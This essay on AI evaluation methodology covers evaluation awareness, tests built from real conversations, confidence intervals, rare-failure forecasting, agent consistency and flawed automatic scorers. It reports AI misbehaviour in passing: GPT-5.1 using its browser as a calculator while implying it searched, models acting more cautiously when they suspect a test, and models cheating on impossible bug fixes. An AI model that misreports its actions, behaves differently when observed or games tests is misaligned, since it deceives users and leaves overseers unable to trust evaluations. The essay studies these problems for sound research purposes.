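Even careful test writers miss failures that nobody has seen. GPT-5.1, for instance, developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator and then behaving as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Probably nobody would have had a reason to write a test for this beforehand. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only across the full range of real use, however much testing comes first.

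### How a test gives itself away

The model under test may also recognise that a generated scenario is a test, whether or not it says so. This is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Some of the clues come from poorly written scenarios. Tool results may contradict each other, a user may behave in ways no real user would, or a tempting opportunity for wrongdoing may be too obvious in the first email. In Petri, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to use specific names and places and to introduce the temptations later and less obviously. It also added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back implausible ones. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets said they were being tested, with a median reduction of 47.3%.

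This also led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought it more likely that some models had missed the opportunities, which had become very inconspicuous, than that the models were behaving better. A more realistic test can therefore fail to cover the situation it was meant to cover.

Other clues come from the task itself. A test of whether a model will resist being shut down has to threaten it with a shutdown, which few real users do. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested how much a more realistic setup could help. They showed a language model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The model was wrong 4.6% of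 the time with ordinary Petri audits in which the target had to fix a bug under a test that no honest fix could pass. When the auditor could use real code, tools and standing instructions, the figure rose to 32.8%.

In a shutdown scenario, the same materials alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the description raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The same model also tended to mistake real conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests, so even a perfectly staged scenario with such requests might arouse suspicion.

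*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual prompts were hard to tell from those of real people, but giving it to a Petri auditor did not make whole audits more realistic. Dish, an addition to Petri, instead runs the target inside the software it would use in deployment. Meridian Labs explains that the auditor then only has to play the human user, because the instructions and tools are real.

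The ordinary tests in wide use can be recognized as tests even more reliably. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. They also counted how often the model under test, another copy of GPT-5.2, reasoned about how it was being overseen.

| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning about oversight |
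|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The two columns measure different things, since a model that can identify a maths test when asked may not do so unprompted while solving the problem. Recognising the test also matters less in maths, where a model can't get the right answer just by behaving better.

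In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports later results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with tools for reading the target's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the target's choices. The score was 6 or higher out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the audit scores for its effect.

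There is little evidence on the size of the effect. In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible bug fixes at about the same rate whether or not the auditor had real materials. Awareness may have made little difference, but the judge could still identify most of the improved audits, and the researchers suggest that models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are being tested. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

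### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of the staging by reusing real conversations. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The company in the invented test could do this with its deposit question if tenants had already used an earlier version of the assistant, since it could then use their real questions instead of imagining them.

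The OpenAI study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Models judged these simulated conversations to be tests 5.12% of the time, almost the same rate as for real ones. An automatic search of the replies would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, although the researchers established this only after the release.

Because the sample reflects real use, OpenAI can treat the share of bad replies as a forecast and check it after release. The frequency of harmful content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rates would hold, because many of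 them stayed about the same. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live service rather than from changes in what people asked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test software had matched the live service perfectly.

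Agents are harder to test this way because a new agent may take actions that the old one didn't, and letting an unreleased model take real actions could do damage, such as deleting files. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. When the simulator had only basic information, a detector mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had access to the original records, a copy of the code and read-only network services. The runs came from OpenAI employees' use of the company's coding agent, for which it had unusually complete records.

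Most outside testers can't get such records. OpenAI acknowledges that conversations are private and labs usually can't share them. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but a weak basis for a decision about a single risk.

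The private sample has gaps as well. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Each test also covered only one new reply, so it couldn't detect problems that build up as a user and the model influence each other over ten messages.

Simulations will still usually miss very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will start making only after a new model can carry them out.

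## What a large number of answers can prove

The perfect marker in the invented test found ordinary errors in 1,600 of the 20,000 saved answers, or 8%. That figure is exact for those answers, but the company wants to know how often the assistant will fail in future. For that, 8% is only an estimate, because another 20,000 prompts would have produced a slightly different count.

### The margin of error

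Count each answer as 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p), where variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of n × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n gives the failure rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p) ÷ n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one:

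standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The true rate, p, is unknown, so testers use the measured rate in its place. For the invented test, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 20,000), which is about 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, here from 7.6% to 8.4%. About 95 out of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urges testers to publish the standard error beside every score.

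The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. A test of 1,000 prompts would have had a standard error of 0.86 points, which is good enough for many decisions about an error rate near 8%. The extra volume matters more for serious errors. The marker found only 20, and an exact calculation gives a range of 0.06% to 0.15% for the true rate, with the top about 2.5 times the bottom.

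Volume also helps in comparing two versions of the assistant. Suppose a new version fails on 7.5% of prompts, half a point less than the old one. If each version had answered its own 20,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.27 points, and the improvement could be luck. When both versions answer the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting their scores prompt by prompt. The versions tend to fail on the same prompts, so much of the variation they share cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error falls to 0.19 points, and the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

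### When prompts share a template

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, which they would not be if they came from 200 templates with 100 versions each. If the assistant has the law on deposits wrong, it will probably fail many of the deposit prompts, so the hundredth version adds little information to the first 99.

The correlation within a template, written ρ, measures how far versions fail together. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if all versions of a template pass or all fail. In a template with m versions, each score is correlated with m − 1 others, and each of those links adds ρ times the variance of a single score. The total variance therefore grows by a factor known as the design effect:

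design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 20,000 prompts then provide as much information about the failure rate as about 1,835 independent prompts (20,000 ÷ 10.9). The standard error rises from 0.19 to 0.63 percentage points, and the interval widens to between 6.8% and 9.2%.

More versions of each template would hardly help. A million prompts from the same 200 templates would still be equivalent to fewer than 2,000 independent ones. Spreading the original 20,000 prompts over 400 templates, with 50 versions each, would raise the effective number of independent prompts to about 3,390.

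Testers can estimate the effect of this correlation from how scores within each group vary together. Miller did this for several public benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and its standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. For MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, it was almost twice as large. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. A tester who leaves out this correction may mistake noise for a difference between models.

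### New prompts or repeated ones

A company that can afford more queries can write new prompts or resend the old ones, and these reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from testing only a sample of the possible questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking the deposit question 1,000 times gives a precise failure rate for that question, but doesn't show how often the model fails on questions about broken boilers.

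Miller separates the two in a formula. If each of n prompts gets K answers, the variance of the measured rate is

variance = (V + W ÷ K) ÷ n

Here V is the variance between prompts, which exists because some are harder than others, and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Repeating prompts reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the average score, while adding prompts reduces both contributions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Collecting two answers per prompt instead of one then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Using four times as many prompts, with one answer each, would cut it by three-quarters.

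If the company can only pay for a fixed number of answers, collecting one answer to each of many prompts always gives the best estimate of the average. Repeating prompts makes more sense when new ones are expensive to write. It is also the only way to learn how reliably the assistant handles a particular question. The tester should average the answers to each repeated prompt before calculating the error, because treating 5,000 prompts with four answers each as 20,000 independent results would make the error look too small.

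Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise between answers in fewer runs, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. A model that picks "true" 60% of the time will pick it every time at temperature zero, so questions that were close to a coin toss become certain passes or certain failures. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce.

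### The questions in the test and the questions outside it

How large the error should be also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all potential questions similar to those.

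The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be almost the same, but their uncertainties differ. The questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy, so its only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because of the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, an account of the document, points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider class of questions. The simple formula at the start suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. To find the right interval, the tester needs repeated answers to the same questions.

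Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. A simple version uses the item response formula behind tinyBenchmarks, but gives every question the same discrimination and treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually with a bell-curve distribution. It can then estimate how hard the existing questions are and how much the difficulty of new ones would vary.

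The researchers applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). The accuracy estimates were close to the ordinary averages, and the confidence intervals were often narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If most questions are very easy or very hard, a bell curve fits badly and the interval may be misleading. The method includes some ways to check for this.

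A large number of answers can also show where variation comes from. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or wrong, but their results on the same logic question varied more between attempts. A developer could look for the table questions that the models tend to get wrong, but the logic failures would be harder to trace to particular questions.

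No calculation can determine which real questions count as "similar" to those in a test. If the company's prompts are all polite questions in English, its confidence interval applies only to questions of that kind.

### Failures that never appeared

The marker found no catastrophic errors. When the measured rate is zero, the standard-error formula also gives zero, which would mean the test had proved the assistant perfectly safe.

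A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If each answer independently has a chance p of a catastrophic error, the chance of n answers without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 20,000 test answers is catastrophic, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, on the rate of catastrophic answers. If people use the assistant ten million times a day, up to 1,500 catastrophic answers a day would be compatible with the test. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 1,500. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning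 against reading zero events as zero risk to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and notes that the same problem is common in clinical trials, where a drug's worst side effect may not occur during the trial.

Many published safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often they would miss a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, would produce no harmful answers 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes just under 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets the paper reviews has 2,100. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

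To bring the bound down to one catastrophic answer a day, the company would need 30 million test answers without a failure. This would take about five months at the pace the provider's limit allowed in the earlier example, 150 minutes for every 20,000 answers. Tests of agents prove less because they include fewer tasks. An agent that completes 50 independent tasks without doing any damage could still do damage in up to 6% of similar tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini, who showed in 1993 how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

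Templates also weaken the bound. If the correlation of 0.1 also held for catastrophic errors, a rough correction would reduce the effective number of answers from 20,000 to 1,835. The bound would then rise to about 1 in 600, or about 16,000 catastrophic errors a day.

The rule also assumes that test prompts are drawn at random from the same population as real prompts. Suppose one user in 100 pastes in a threatening letter from a landlord, and no test prompt contains one. The assistant could give disastrous advice to all 100,000 of these users each day and still make no catastrophic errors in the test. The bound of 1,500 would be wrong by a factor of more than 60, and testing another million prompts without such letters would make it look more precise without correcting it.

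The rule of three requires a definition of the failure in advance, and some kinds of failure haven't been named yet. Statisticians can still estimate the chance of meeting a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If some kinds are still turning up for the first time, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. If the marker sorted all the errors by kind and ten kinds had a single example each, the chance that the next answer contains a new kind would be about 10 in 20,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Each of the experiment's 1,000 trials drew 3,000 sessions at random, with repeats allowed, from 4,961 recorded coding sessions. Since the full collection was known, the bound could be compared with the true chance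 of meeting an unseen kind. But the test sessions and the "real" ones came from the same collection, and a company testing an unreleased assistant can't count on its tests matching real use that closely.

### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, as well as recording a pass or a fail. Two prompts may both produce safe answers in a test, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test.

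They first estimate the elicitation probability of every test prompt and rank the prompts. The highest probability among 1,000 prompts serves as an estimate of the worst one should expect in 1,000 uses. They then convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

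For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then produce the failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have missed the failure.

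To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 requests and compared it with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were one in 100. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than just the worst.

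A large set of prompts can be likely to produce a harmful answer even if each prompt is very unlikely to. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

The forecasts can fail in several ways. A line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test, and a small test may contain none of the most dangerous kind. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same population, but people who want to misuse a model change their requests when one fails. The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular assistant's may be millions of times the size of the test. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every rewording.

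*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last weakness by estimating the chance that a model gives any answer a judge considers harmful. Estimating this by brute force takes a great many samples. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when asked once at its most predictable setting. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request at a normal temperature, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

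To avoid so much sampling, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected the estimate for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

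Angell and colleagues also used the more efficient estimates to measure how much wording matters. They had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user phrases the request differently. However, estimates for 30% of the reworded requests did predict the highest risks among the rest.

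The method needs access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which outside testers rarely have. The researchers tried it only on small models that answered single questions without a long chain of reasoning. The estimate also leaves out any harmful answer that the judge doesn't recognize as harmful.

### Passing every time

A single run of the invented test can't show whether 8% of prompts always get a bad answer or every prompt gets a bad answer 8% of the time, because either would produce about 1,600 errors. In the first case, the company can find the 1,600 prompts and work on them. In the second, any tenant may get a bad answer, and if eight tenants ask the deposit question, the chance that all eight get a sound answer is only about 51%. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that repeated runs should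 be a basic requirement, even though eight runs cost eight times as much as one.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistency along with their benchmark. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c succeeded, the estimate for that task is

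C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate for two in a row is 28 ÷ 45, or 62%. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits programming, where a tester can run several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from a later attempt that would have succeeded.

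On the 115 retail tasks, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was about 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success on each attempt, and 61% if the agent had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure lies between the two, so the agent must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

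Agents have become much more accurate since GPT-4o was released in 2024. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents have also become more consistent. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, with five runs per task. For each task they calculated (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed.

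Consistency remained low even among the newest models and did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Five runs give only a rough estimate of consistency on any one task. An agent whose success was a coin toss would still average a score of 0.2, because some runs would match by chance. The average across many tasks is more informative, but the researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have given more consistent results.

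They also had to leave out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Agents scored much higher on the remaining 26 tasks, but they weren't reliably more consistent.

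## Scoring answers with keys and programs

A program can score an answer almost instantly if it has something definite to compare it with, such as an answer key, a set of tests or the expected contents of a database. It can still pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic scorers, mainly those used to train models, and concluded that whether a scorer leans towards false acceptances or false rejections depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its general type.

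### Matching words and numbers

The simplest scorer, exact match, passes a reply only if it matches the key exactly. For the planet item, it accepts "B" and rejects "(B)", "B." and "Mercury". It accepts a wrong answer only if the key is wrong, though a model that guesses at random among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

Models often explain their answers, so a harness may first have to extract the answer from the text. If the correct answer is B, a program that takes the last letter in brackets would reject "The answer is (B), not (D)" and accept "I'd choose (A) over (B)." Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

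Substring matching passes any reply that contains the key. "It isn't Mercury" would pass, and so would a reply that listed all four planets. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that τ-bench, the customer-service test, scored 2% of its airline tasks this way. An agent could pass those tasks by printing the whole database.

Automatic scorers can reject correct numerical answers because the same value can be written in several forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability question with the key 448/15625. A model answered 0.028672, which is exactly the same number, and a rule-based scorer rejected it. On 500 maths problems, that scorer wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as a judge on the same set wrongly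 rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

A scorer can convert both values to decimals and allow a small difference, called a tolerance. A relative tolerance grows with the size of the key:

accept if |answer − key| ≤ t × |key|

If the relative tolerance t is 0.0001 and the key is 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so the scorer accepts 10,001. This is reasonable for a measured distance but wrong for a count. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found this fault in one of four scorers for maths answers. That scorer rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every one it could process when the key was 10,000 or more. A tolerance can also be too tight. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's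 accepted ranges were too narrow, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

Xin's method needed no human marking. It rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a mistake. The four scorers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one scorer, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Two settings of the same software library produced different scores for half of the answers.

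Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's figures don't show how far any published score is off. But if one model ends its answers with a full stop and another doesn't, a scorer with this fault could rank one above the other even if their answers are otherwise identical.

### Running code and checking proofs

Unit tests run submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Suppose a model must write a function that adds up deductions from a deposit, and the only test enters £50 and £30 and expects £80. A function that always returns £80 would pass, while a correct one would fail if the test called it by a name not given in the instructions.

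More tests reduce the first problem. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by up to 29%. But the extra tests must differ in ways that can expose errors. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran each program on many random numbers but always arranged them in tables of the same shape. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

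Formal proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. It rejects a sound proof written in ordinary English, and it rejects a proof with a gap that any mathematician could fill. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions.

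The formal statement may still differ from the intended problem. If the translator includes contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them and a proof is worthless. If the translator leaves out a necessary condition, the statement may be false, in which case no model can prove it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults of these and other kinds, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. They also describe a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

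### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench became a standard measure of programming ability because it uses real software repairs. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair. The model must change the code so that tests that failed before the original repair now pass, without breaking tests that already passed. The model doesn't see the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

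By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the tasks and selected the 138 that the model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and another team checked any problem they reported.

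The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation" that the bug report didn't mention, which made many valid patches fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one repair had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

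The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16% of the 500. The selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones. If a task's tests were so weak that almost any patch passed, o3 would have solved it every time and the audit would have left it out.

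Memorization made the scores even harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to release notes that named a parameter required by the hidden tests. A model that had seen the original fix in training could pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

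OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and together identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number may be higher. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This estimate may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete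 repairs.

The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. At least ten points of the top score must then have come from broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or memorized solutions.

### An agent that does nothing

Tests that check the final state of a database, such as τ-bench, avoid many problems with wording because the program ignores most of what the agent says. Rabanser and colleagues call this check a rigorous criterion for whether the agent both understood the task and acted correctly.

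Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned only empty replies on the original airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the empty-reply agent passed, a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should be unchanged at the end. The program therefore passes both an agent that looked up the ticket and explained the rule and one that ignored the customer. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness.

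An agent that does nothing can score 38% on the airline tasks without knowing any airline rules. Publishing the do-nothing score beside every other score would make this clear, and Zhu and colleagues recommend such baselines.

State checks also reject good work. If a customer would accept either of two flights but the expected database contains only one, an agent that books the other fails. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working properly because the websites changed after the benchmark's release. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

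### Patches that pass but aren't usable

Even a sound set of unit tests covers only part of what makes a patch acceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. All the patches in the main comparison had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

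Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the original bug.

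The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors usually can. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on their ability and expects better instructions to prevent many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use.

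METR found few false rejections. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch in only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution. METR looked at patches that models had submitted, and those may have been wrong for other reasons as well.

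### Why totals hide these faults

A total score doesn't show which answers the scorer got wrong. The do-nothing agent's 38% looks like the score of a mediocre agent. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's HCAST task set that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. Anyone who saw only the score could reasonably have thought the model was weaker than it was.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several scorers with human labels on 120 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and weighted the results to represent 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's own scoring wrongly passed 7.0% of the conversations and wrongly failed 11.2%, so the overall pass rate was only about four points too low even though 18% of the individual scores were wrong.

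More runs can't correct this. If a scorer accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, then on average

measured pass rate = a + (1 − a − b) × true pass rate

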